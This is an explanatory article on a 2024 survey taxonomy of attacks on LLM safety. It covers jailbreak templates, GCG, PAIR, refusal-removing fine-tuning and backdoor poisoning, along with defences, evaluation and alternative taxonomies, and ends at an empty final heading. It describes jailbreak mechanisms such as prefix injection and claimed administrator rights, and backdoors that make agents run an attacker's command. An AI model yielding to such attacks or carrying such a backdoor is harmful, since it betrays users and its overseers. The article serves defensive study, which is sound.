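# The taxonomy of attacks in Zhichen Dong and co-authors' survey of LLM conversation safety

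## The survey, its scope and its picture of an attack

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are LLMs trained further to hold a conversation. The companies behind them also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or a cyberattack, but users and researchers keep finding ways around the refusals. By early 2024 the literature on such attacks had grown large enough to need sorting, and *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed a taxonomy. It divides attacks first by whether they act on a finished model or during its training, and then mostly by how the attacker makes them.

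Zhichen Dong, Zhanhui Zhou, Chao Yang, Jing Shao and Yu Qiao all listed the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as their address, and Dong and Zhou contributed equally. They posted the survey on arXiv on 14 February 2024 and revised it twice in March, finishing on 27 March. It was published that June in the proceedings of NAACL, the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conference met in Mexico City. Dong and Zhou also helped to devise emulated disalignment, an attack that the survey's final version includes but its first does not. Dong has since led *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), again with Zhou as an equal contributor. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* examines how much of a coming reply a model's internal state already encodes when it has only read the prompt. Dong has also co-authored two papers of 2026 on choosing prompts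 and on faster text generation.

### The basic terms

Training sets an LLM's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. The first and longest round, on general text, gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, a developer adjusts the weights using a smaller set of chosen examples. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Dong and colleagues call it safety alignment, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it safety fine-tuning in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*. After training, the model answers prompts with its weights fixed, a stage called inference. Because the model learned its refusals from examples, other examples can undo them, and all the survey's training-time attacks depend on this.

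Bengio and colleagues define red teaming as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities by dedicated people or teams. The survey uses the term more narrowly, for undisguised harmful requests of the kind a user might type. It treats jailbreaks separately, as changes to such a request, or to its setting, that get a safety-trained model to comply. This can confuse readers used to the broader meaning, because a company's red team will normally try jailbreaks too.

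An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. Someone with white-box access can see the model's weights and its gradients, which show how small changes would shift the model's output, while someone with black-box access sees only the replies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, gets white-box access. An ordinary ChatGPT customer has black-box access. Some customers fall in between, because several companies let them fine-tune a proprietary model through an online service and so change weights they never see. Dong and colleagues count these services among the routes for training-time attacks.

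### What the authors set out to cover

Dong and colleagues thought that no earlier survey had covered attacks, defences and evaluation together. Some dealt with the social impact of unsafe models, as Laura Weidinger and colleagues did in 2021. Others covered only a subset of methods. Among the examples they cite is a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The new survey covers all three topics in fourteen pages of proceedings, several of them references, so most methods get only a sentence.

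The authors kept the range of models narrow. They study autoregressive conversational LLMs, which write a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each in the light of the prompt and of everything written so far. In symbols, the probability of a reply y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a prompt x, is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The opening words of a reply influence all the later ones, so some attacks aim only at getting the model to begin by agreeing. The survey covers both models fresh from general training, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, and fine-tuned ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat. Only models with safety training have refusals to get around, and the others usually comply with a plain request.

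Dong and colleagues define safety as the absence of harmful information in a model's replies. Because this definition places the harm in the text of the reply, it does not cover the damage a model does by deleting a customer's files. The survey is also limited to text, so it excludes attacks that use images or recordings. The definition is fairly broad in other respects, since it includes toxic language, discrimination, breaches of privacy and misinformation, and a model can produce misinformation without being attacked. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the focus on conversation as a limitation of their work.

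### An attack from request to judgement

The survey contains a tree of classes and a diagram that shows a single attack as a chain of steps. The diagram is probably the better guide to how the classes relate.

The chain starts with a plain harmful request. Crowdworkers can write these requests, or a second LLM can imitate the crowdworkers and produce requests in bulk. Researchers running experiments usually take them from a published dataset. The attacker can then add a jailbreak, either by inserting the request into a reusable template or by having another model rewrite it individually. Dong and colleagues judge plain requests ineffective against models with built-in safety, so an attacker who cannot change the weights usually needs a jailbreak.

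The prompt then goes to a model, which is either the original or a poisoned one whose weights the attacker has already changed by fine-tuning on chosen data. The model produces a reply, and a person or a program judges from it whether the attack succeeded.

The prompt can be plain, placed in a template or rewritten, and the model can be original or poisoned, which gives six routes through the chain. A plain request to the original model is the baseline. A plain request to a poisoned model is the simplest form of fine-tuning attack, and the prompt needs no disguise because fine-tuning has already removed the model's refusals. An attacker can also change both the prompt and the model by sending a rewritten request to a poisoned model. A backdoor attack depends on both changes, because the attacker fine-tunes the model to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the prompt.

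So the classes are stages that an attacker can combine, at least as much as they are alternatives. The survey obscures this a little by introducing inference-time and training-time attacks as two main categories. Red-team attacks are the oddest case, because the tree lists them beside the two kinds of jailbreak as a third type of inference-time attack, while in the chain they supply the input for both kinds.

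Reading the classes as stages also affects how to interpret a result. If a rewritten request gets a harmful reply from a poisoned model, that alone doesn't show whether the rewriting or the poisoning caused it. To find out, the experimenter would have to send the plain request to the poisoned model and the rewritten request to the original model, then compare the replies.

### Defences and evaluation

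Dong and colleagues arrange defences in three layers, with safety training at the centre. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each prompt with one good reply and trains the model to make that reply more likely. Some methods also make harmful replies less likely. Preference methods train the model on several replies to each prompt, ranked by safety. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler variant that does not need a separate model to score replies.

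The middle layer, inference guidance, does not change the model's weights. It usually uses the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model along with the conversation. These instructions may stress safety or tell the model to check its own answers. A method called RAIN instead changes how the model chooses tokens. It explores what each candidate token might lead to, scores the results for safety, and adjusts the probabilities before a token is chosen. The outermost layer consists of filters, which inspect the incoming request or the outgoing reply. The survey's examples include OpenAI's Moderation and Google's Perspective.

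This looks like what Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that some still work when one fails. But the layers may not be fully independent. According to the survey, a good system prompt works by activating safety abilities that the model already has. A fine-tuning attack may leave little to activate. A filter is a separate program and survives such an attack, but only where the company runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filter out.

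For evaluation, the survey uses the same chain with defences in place around the model. It lists 13 public datasets of harmful requests and related material, ranging in size from TruthfulQA's 817 questions to ToxiGen's 137,405 statements. Twelve of the 13 deal with toxicity, which in the survey includes hacking and crime, but only three deal with misinformation and two with privacy. Only HH-RedTeam, a collection of 38,961 requests from human red-teamers, covers all four of the survey's topics. Eleven datasets are in English only, and the other two also include Chinese. Red-Eval and FFT come with jailbreak templates already wrapped around the requests, which merges the first two steps of the chain and makes it harder to see what the template contributed.

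The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful reply. For N requests x₁ to x_N and the replies y₁ to y_N,

ASR = (J(x₁, y₁) + … + J(x_N, y_N)) / N,

where J is 1 if the judge sees a success and 0 if not. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in J. People can read the replies, which is slow. A keyword program looks for typical words of refusal and records a success whenever it finds none. A general-purpose LLM such as GPT-4 can act as judge, reading request and reply together and returning a 0 or a 1. Or the experimenter can use a trained classifier, a model that has learned to recognise toxic text.

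These judges can disagree widely. Suppose that out of 100 attempts a model openly refuses 60, dodges 25 by changing the subject, and complies with 15. A keyword program will give an ASR of 40%, because the dodges contain no word of refusal, while a careful reader will give 15%. Dong and colleagues cite this weakness of keyword matching as the reason for using LLMs as judges. They also note that replies that are harmful but do not follow the request inflate the count, and they describe measuring textual overlap with a reference answer as a way to exclude them. The success rate can also depend on an attack's wording. In one experiment they cite, Huachuan Qiu and colleagues replaced words in an attack and saw its success rate change significantly. Dong and colleagues found no standard measure of the time and computation an attack takes.

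### Problems that remain open

Three problems remain unsolved in the attacks, defences and measures that Dong and colleagues describe. One is that many of the attacks follow a fixed pattern, which developers can patch once they have seen it. Going by the survey's account of safety training, a developer who has seen a particular role-play trick can add safe responses to it to the training data. A high success rate at publication may therefore mean little a year later. But patching will not necessarily stop attacks in the long run. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the Bengio report, users can still obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and ordinary rephrasing has no single pattern for a developer to patch.

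ASR also doesn't measure false refusals. A model with heavy safety training may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, the best possible score. Some of the training methods in the survey are designed to balance safety against helpfulness, but an evaluation that reports only ASR doesn't show how well they do so.

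The last is the lack of common standards for evaluation, which remained a problem after the survey. Nearly two years later, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared, using jailbreaking as their running example. Drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences and on inferential statistics, they concluded that many claims about which attack works better, or which system is safer, compare unlike quantities or rely on measurements of low validity. The survey's list of datasets and judges makes that easy to believe. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking the survey's classes of attack.

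## How the survey sorts attacks

Dong and colleagues do not rank the attacks they collected. They sort them, and the full tree looks like this:

- **Inference-time attacks** change only the prompt.
  - *Red-team attacks* are plain harmful requests.
    - Human red teaming: people write them.
    - Model red teaming: a second LLM generates them.
  - *Template-based attacks* put any request into one reusable text.
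    - Heuristic: people write the template.
      - Explicit: it presses the model to obey.
      - Implicit: it moves the request into another encoding or scenario.
    - Optimisation-based: a program searches for the template.
      - Token-level: a string of tokens, usually nonsense (GCG).
      - Expression-level: readable natural language.
  - *Neural prompt-to-prompt attacks* use a second model to rewrite each request individually (PAIR, TAP).
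- **Training-time attacks** change the weights.
  - Fine-tuning that removes refusals.
  - Backdoors, which act only when a trigger appears.

Dong and colleagues use a different criterion at each level of the taxonomy. They first separate attacks by whether the attacker alters the prompt or the model's weights. They then divide prompt attacks by whether the request is disguised and, if so, whether one disguise is used for every request or each request gets its own. Reusable disguises, called templates, are divided by whether a person or a program makes them, and then by how they work or what they look like.

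### Plain requests

Crowdworkers who write red-team requests sometimes use software to help. Some researchers have a second LLM write the requests instead, either by instructing an off-the-shelf model or by training one with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Neural prompt-to-prompt attacks also use an LLM to write prompts, but there the LLM disguises an existing request.

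### Templates that people write

A template is a fixed text with a gap for a harmful request. Dong and colleagues call a template "heuristic" if people wrote it using their knowledge of how models behave.

Some explicit templates include instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. Others include instructions to begin with a phrase of agreement, which influences the rest of the reply. In a few-shot attack, the template contains invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

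Implicit templates rely on domains where the model follows instructions well but has weaker safeguards. The attacker can change the encoding by putting the request into Morse code, splitting it into fragments or translating it into a language that safety training barely covered. The model learned to read Morse code from general training, but the much smaller set of safety examples probably contained few refusals in Morse code. The attacker can also change the scenario by presenting the request as part of a story, a role-play, a translation exercise or a piece of code to complete.

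Dong and colleagues take the distinction between explicit and implicit templates from a 2023 paper by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues. The distinction probably matters for defending models. Training a model to put its safety rules above a user's commands should help against explicit templates in general, but each new encoding or scenario used in an implicit template may need its own safety examples.

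### Templates found by search

Writing templates by hand takes time and ingenuity, so researchers have automated it. An optimisation-based method gives each candidate template a score and searches for one that scores higher. The score is usually the log-probability of an agreeing opening. For harmful requests x₁ to x_N and an opening t, the method looks for the template s that maximises

log P(t | s, x₁) + … + log P(t | s, x_N).

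Adding up over many requests favours a template that works for all of them over one that works brilliantly for a single request.

Text is hard to optimise because it is discrete. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each number slightly in the direction that improves the score, but a token can only be replaced with a different one. Trying every possibility is infeasible too, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. Dong and colleagues describe two ways round this. One replaces the choice of token with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can handle. The other, which GCG uses, treats the gradients as a rough guide to which substitutions are worth testing.

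Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in July 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The survey classifies GCG, which is often listed separately from templates, as an optimisation-based, token-level template. The word "universal" in the paper's title helps to explain why, since a universal string works with many different requests, as a template must. A transferable string also works on models other than those used in the search. The search needs white-box access to at least one model, but the attacker can then try the finished string on a model with only black-box access.

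A model can meet the objective by agreeing at first and then writing nothing useful, and keyword judges can miss this. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues followed Zou's keyword test, whose list includes "I'm sorry" and "illegal". An empty agreement counts as a success on that test, while a harmful reply that mentions the law may count as a failure.

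Token-level strings are also easy to detect. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it is very high for strings that no person would write, so a filter can reject prompts above some threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) supports this, although it covers instructions hidden in material the model reads, not jailbreaks. In tests on Gemini models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a strict filter would block some legitimate prompts.

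Dong and colleagues say this ease of detection motivated expression-level methods, which search for a template in natural language. These methods often start from human work. AutoDan and DeceptPrompt improve well-known hand-written jailbreaks with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best candidates and keep the better versions. MasterKey fine-tunes an LLM to refine existing templates. AutoDAN, a separate method by Sicheng Zhu and colleagues, includes fluency in its objective, but the survey puts it at token level.

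### Rewriting each request

Dong and colleagues separate neural prompt-to-prompt attacks from templates because a template that works for one request may work poorly for another. In these attacks, a second model, usually an LLM, rewrites each request while preserving its meaning, often over several rounds.

Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). It uses an attacker LLM that receives its earlier attempts on the target LLM, along with their scores, and writes a new version. TAP, by Anay Mehrotra and colleagues, combines rewriting with a search through a tree of candidates. Other attacks in this class use several cooperating LLMs, or train an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

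PAIR needs only black-box access and no specialised hardware. Chao and colleagues found jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini-Pro, but struggled with Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR succeeds within twenty queries, a more than 250-fold improvement over methods such as GCG. That comparison overstates PAIR's advantage for an attacker with many requests, who can find one GCG string and reuse it on every request it works for, but must run PAIR again each time.

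### Training-time attacks

The more direct kind of training-time attack removes the model's refusals altogether. The attacker fine-tunes the model on, for example, invented questions with compliant answers, or role-play in which the assistant is submissive. Dong and colleagues claim that even a small amount of such data can seriously weaken a safety-trained model. As evidence that fine-tuning services expose closed models to this attack too, they cite a 2023 study in which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections.

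A backdoor is harder to detect because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning and in the human feedback used for reinforcement learning.

### Later findings on poisoned training data

Research published in October 2025 strongly supported the claim about small amounts of data, but also corrected it. Earlier work on poisoning a model's first round of training assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the absolute number of documents matters instead.

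Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

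A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Dong and colleagues wrote of a small "portion" of poisoned data, but "a small number" now seems the better description.

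This result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and few attackers would want it. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor survives clean training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them from poisoned documents, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent issue a command the attacker chose, survived the clean training and was stronger in the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least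 once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a test of ability would not have exposed them.

However, this took far more than 250 documents. By simple scaling, a rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to produce gibberish but far too few for a reliable attack on an agent. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the planted command was always the same.

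### Later findings on harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning that removes refusals now needs very little data. Microsoft (2026) reported that training on many replies to one fairly mild harmful prompt undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models, and that the effect spread to kinds of harm absent from the prompt. The data doesn't need to look harmful either. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in 16 models, including closed Gemini and GPT models.

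This is a problem for a company that screens customers' data to protect its fine-tuning service. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes datasets in which no single item reveals the attack. The company could instead make the model more resistant before any customer fine-tunes it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two such methods, but experiments on Llama 2 7B showed a trade-off, and no option was best overall.

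*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough test of such defences so far. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, mostly by harmful fine-tuning but also by innocent fine-tuning of the kind a developer might do. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched through 40 trials and picked the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because an attacker gains little from a model that never refuses but has lost its abilities. Without the limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in one case.

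On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, the worst attack raised every model's score above 0.74, including five models to which other researchers had already applied defences. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defence called TAR slightly lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score under malicious attack, from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models.

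Defences did better when the attack was much weaker, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This suggests that current defences may be useful against light contamination, though not against a determined attacker who has the weights. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but brief tests on models of 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that strengthen refusals, not methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place.

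The survey's point about closed models is also becoming less true of OpenAI, which is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and cut off inactive ones in July. Its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud, for example, has a guide for Gemini customers called *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

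### The case for the scheme

The tree is useful to a defender because an attack's place in it shows what the attacker must control and whether the attack is reusable or custom-made.

| Class | What the attacker must control | Reusable or made to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team attack | The prompt | A separate request each time |
| Heuristic template | The prompt | Reusable |
| Token-level template | The prompt, and a white-box model for the search | Reusable |
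| Expression-level template | The prompt, and a means of scoring candidates | Reusable |
| Neural prompt-to-prompt attack | The prompt, a second model and usually repeated queries | Made to measure |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | The weights, or access to a fine-tuning service | Reusable: the altered model needs no disguise |
| Backdoor | Some training data, and usually the trigger in the prompt | Reusable wherever the trigger appears |

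A company can work out which attacks it can rule out from what each one requires the attacker to control. If it keeps its model's weights private and sells no fine-tuning, outsiders cannot remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. They can still poison web documents that the company may collect, so it also needs to watch its data supply. A developer that releases the weights can no longer control how others fine-tune the model.

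Whether an attack is reusable affects how a defender should respond to a successful one. A template can spread quickly because anyone can copy it, but a developer can also patch its fixed pattern, whatever request it contains. A developer learns less from a single PAIR rewrite, because the next request will be disguised differently. The developer has to train against the method or look for signs of the process, such as a user sending many versions of one request.

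Even the fine distinction between token-level and expression-level templates is useful in practice, because a perplexity filter works well only against the token-level ones.

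## Taxonomies built on other principles

Dong and colleagues mostly sort attacks by how the attacker makes them. Other researchers have sorted many of the same attacks by the weakness in safety training that lets them work, by what the prompt does to the model, by the access the attacker needs, or by the attacker's goal and the defence that fails. Their purposes also range from explaining jailbreaks to finding gaps in safety tests.

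### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) wanted to explain why jailbreaks exist. They considered an attacker who can only type into a chat window and who modifies a prompt that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt. They proposed that such an attacker can exploit two weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

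Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model tends to comply because its training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal rarely follows such a phrase in the general text the model learned from, so the model goes on to answer the request. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the apologies and other wording that refusals usually contain.

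Wei and colleagues traced this conflict to the training objective. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback, training maximises a quantity of roughly this form:

human-preference score − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to general text),

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Those terms reward the model for staying close to what it was before, so they can pull against safety even during safety training. A larger model with the same objective would have the same conflict.

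Mismatched generalisation occurs when general training gives the model abilities that safety training did not cover, such as reading Morse code. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests can exploit the same gap. A larger model may be more vulnerable because it can read encodings that a smaller one cannot.

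Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by building new attacks based on it and then changing single details. For instance, prefix injection became much weaker when they replaced the phrase of agreement with a plain greeting. This is good evidence that the phrase matters, but they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, and they acknowledge that their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

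The two weaknesses closely match the survey's explicit and implicit templates. Explicit templates, which press the model to obey, exploit competing objectives. The survey's description of implicit templates is close to the definition of mismatched generalisation.

Yet *Jailbroken* is not in the survey's reference list. The "Wei et al. (2023)" that Dong and colleagues cite is a paper by Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang on attacking and defending models with a few example exchanges. The idea probably reached the survey through Mozes, He and colleagues (2023), from whom Dong and colleagues take the explicit–implicit split. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, the paper by Mozes, He and colleagues, summarises both weaknesses and names *Jailbroken* as the source.

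The match is poorest for role-play. Dong and colleagues count role-play as implicit because it changes the scenario. But Wei and colleagues explain DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared role-play jailbreak, by competing objectives, because it gives dense instructions for playing a character and requires the reply to begin with fixed text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draw a similar line. Both use an educational pretext as an example of competing objectives, although the survey would count a false pretext as a change of scenario. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a single prompt can exploit both weaknesses, as Wei and colleagues' strongest attacks deliberately did.

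### What the prompt does to the model

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) classified prompts by the mechanism that gets them past the safeguards. They were more interested in detecting jailbreaks than in explaining them, and many deployed filters classify text by the kind of harm it contains. They chose a different principle because harm categories help little when an attacker spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages and the harm becomes explicit only late in the conversation.

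They merged earlier taxonomies and refined the result using 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. These came from an exercise at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian–English model called Minerva-7B. The taxonomy has seven families, with more specific techniques on two levels below them:

- *Impersonation and fictional scenarios*: the attacker gives the model a role, or presents the request as part of a story, a game or supposed research.
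- *Privilege escalation*: the attacker claims administrator rights or tells the model that its restrictions are off.
- *Persuasion*: the attacker applies social pressure, such as false authority, urgency, praise or threats.
- *Cognitive overload*: the attacker buries the request in distracting tasks, puzzles or very long text.
- *Encoding and obfuscation*: the attacker changes the request's surface with misspellings, ciphers or rarely used languages.
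- *Goal-conflicting attacks*: the attacker adds aims that clash with safety, for example by forbidding refusals.
- *Data poisoning*: the attacker fills the conversation with false premises or bad examples, or escalates in small steps.

Giarrusso and colleagues link encoding and obfuscation to mismatched generalisation, and goal-conflicting attacks to competing objectives. The categories correspond only partly; for example, they put distracting tasks under cognitive overload, whereas Wei and colleagues put them under mismatched generalisation. The extra families make sense for detection because a claim of administrator rights and a plea of urgency are worded differently, even if they exploit the same weakness. A conversation can also belong to several families, as with DAN, which combines a fictional frame with conflicting goals.

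The seven families cover only prompts, mainly ones that people write and other people can understand. Giarrusso and colleagues treat automatic attacks as a separate dimension and, in an appendix, divide them into feedback-driven optimisation, genetic algorithms and refinement by an LLM. GCG, which uses gradients to search for a token string, belongs to the optimisation group. But the encoding family includes a technique for short trigger phrases, and the description of that technique cites the GCG paper, so a GCG string could go in either category. When labelling the students' conversations, Giarrusso and colleagues put those that relied mainly on such strings under automatic attacks.

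The name "data poisoning" is more likely to mislead. In the survey, it means corrupting a model's training data, which changes the model's weights, while *Guarding the Guardrails* uses it for corrupting the conversation, which doesn't change them. Mozes and colleagues use the term in the survey's sense, so *Guarding the Guardrails* seems to be the exception.

The two meanings of "data poisoning" call for different defences. To guard against poisoned training data, a developer needs to check where the data came from and test the finished model for backdoors. These checks would not catch a user who manipulates a sound model over ten messages. Catching that user requires a monitor that reads the whole conversation. The difference in meaning also gives some attacks two names. Dong and colleagues class few-shot attacks as explicit templates, while Giarrusso and colleagues call them data poisoning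 when they contain many invented exchanges.

### What access the attacker has

An older and more familiar way to divide attacks is by the attacker's access to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this the top level of their taxonomy in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*. Their white-box attacks use the model's gradients or logits (the raw scores behind its choice of each token), or fine-tune the model. Their black-box attacks fill in a template, rewrite the prompt in another language or code, or have an LLM generate the prompt. Yi and colleagues thought earlier taxonomies had neglected the connection between attacks and defences, so they drew a diagram showing which defences had worked against which attacks.

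Grouping attacks by the access they require to the model puts GCG beside harmful fine-tuning, because both are white-box. The survey puts them in opposite halves of its taxonomy because GCG changes only the prompt.

Classifying attacks first by the attacker's access to the model is practical because someone who runs a proprietary model can set aside whole branches of the taxonomy. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) explains that white-box methods are often infeasible against such models, so black-box attacks are the more realistic threat.

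But the white-box and black-box categories overlap. An attacker can find a GCG string on an open model and use it on a closed one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) still follows the division by Yi and colleagues, but it has a separate category for white-box attacks whose prompts transfer, although its own attacker has only black-box access. Attacks that use logits are also hard to classify, because some attackers can see the logits but not the weights. Attacks through fine-tuning services may be the hardest to classify, since customers never see the weights they change, but Yi and colleagues list all fine-tuning attacks as white-box. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying attacks by whether the weights change, not by whether the attacker can see them.

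Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) kept access as the first division in *SoK*, their systematisation of knowledge, but used looser subcategories. They coded 272 studies, using GPT-4.1 for a preliminary grouping and then reviewing the papers by hand. In their taxonomy, black-box attacks modify the prompt, search for a better one, use other LLMs, work over several turns or exploit known weaknesses of models. White-box attacks modify the model or use its internal signals to optimise a prompt. The taxonomy also includes grey-box access, in which the attacker sees limited signals such as token probabilities.

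Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies to it, because a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. They cite GCG, for example, both under white-box manipulation of prefixes and suffixes and under a black-box heading that covers searches on surrogate models. This deals with transfer better than a single label can, but the classes overlap, so adding up the attacks in each would count some of them more than once.

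Hong and colleagues also separate causes from procedures, with one taxonomy for attacks, another for vulnerabilities and a third for defences. The vulnerability taxonomy lists nine kinds of weakness, including role-play and overreliance on users' instructions. An attack can therefore have one label for what the attacker does and another for the weakness it probably exploits. They warn that the labels alone do not establish why an attack works.

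### What the attacker wants and which defence fails

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether public benchmarks, taken together, test for the full range of attacks. They needed a taxonomy that would show which kinds of attack the benchmarks missed as well as which they tested often. They also wanted to standardize the names of attacks, since GCG alone appeared under 29 different names.

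Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, started from 932 papers published between 2023 and 2026. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, merged these into 2,521 groups, and arranged the attacks in a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves. None of the 932 papers mentioned the attacks at 106 of these leaves, which the team added from other security literature and its own reasoning about threats.

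A separate grid classifies each leaf by target and technique. Its four rows come from STRIDE, an established checklist of security threats:

- *Safety and alignment bypass*, where the attacker wants harmful output.
- *System and tool hijacking*, where the attacker wants the model to take an action.
- *Information exfiltration*, where the attacker wants private data.
- *Service disruption*, where the attacker wants to make the system slow, expensive or useless.

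Iyer and colleagues separate harmful output (the first row), such as writing malicious code for an attacker, from harmful actions (the second row), such as running that code. They do this because content filters address harmful output, while harmful actions call for access controls and isolation.

The six columns stand for techniques, each defined by a defence that would stop it:

| Technique | Defence that would stop it |
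|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always keeps its instructions in the right order of priority |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that can decode any representation of a request |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound |
| Indirect injection | A model that never confuses outside data with its operator's or user's instructions |
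| Model internals | Protections in the model's architecture |

Dong and colleagues define safety by the content of replies, so most of their survey falls within the top row. Most research has also gone into that row, which holds 377 of the 507 leaves. The other rows show how much lies outside conversation safety, including attacks that run up a company's bill while the model's answers remain correct.

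Five of the 24 cells are empty. Iyer and colleagues consider three of them gaps in the literature. The other two would require an attacker to defeat two defences in one attack, as when hidden instructions in a web page must first pass as legitimate and then overcome the model's safety training. Each leaf has only one cell, so the grid handles such combinations less well than Hong and colleagues' multiple labels.

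### Four attacks in four schemes

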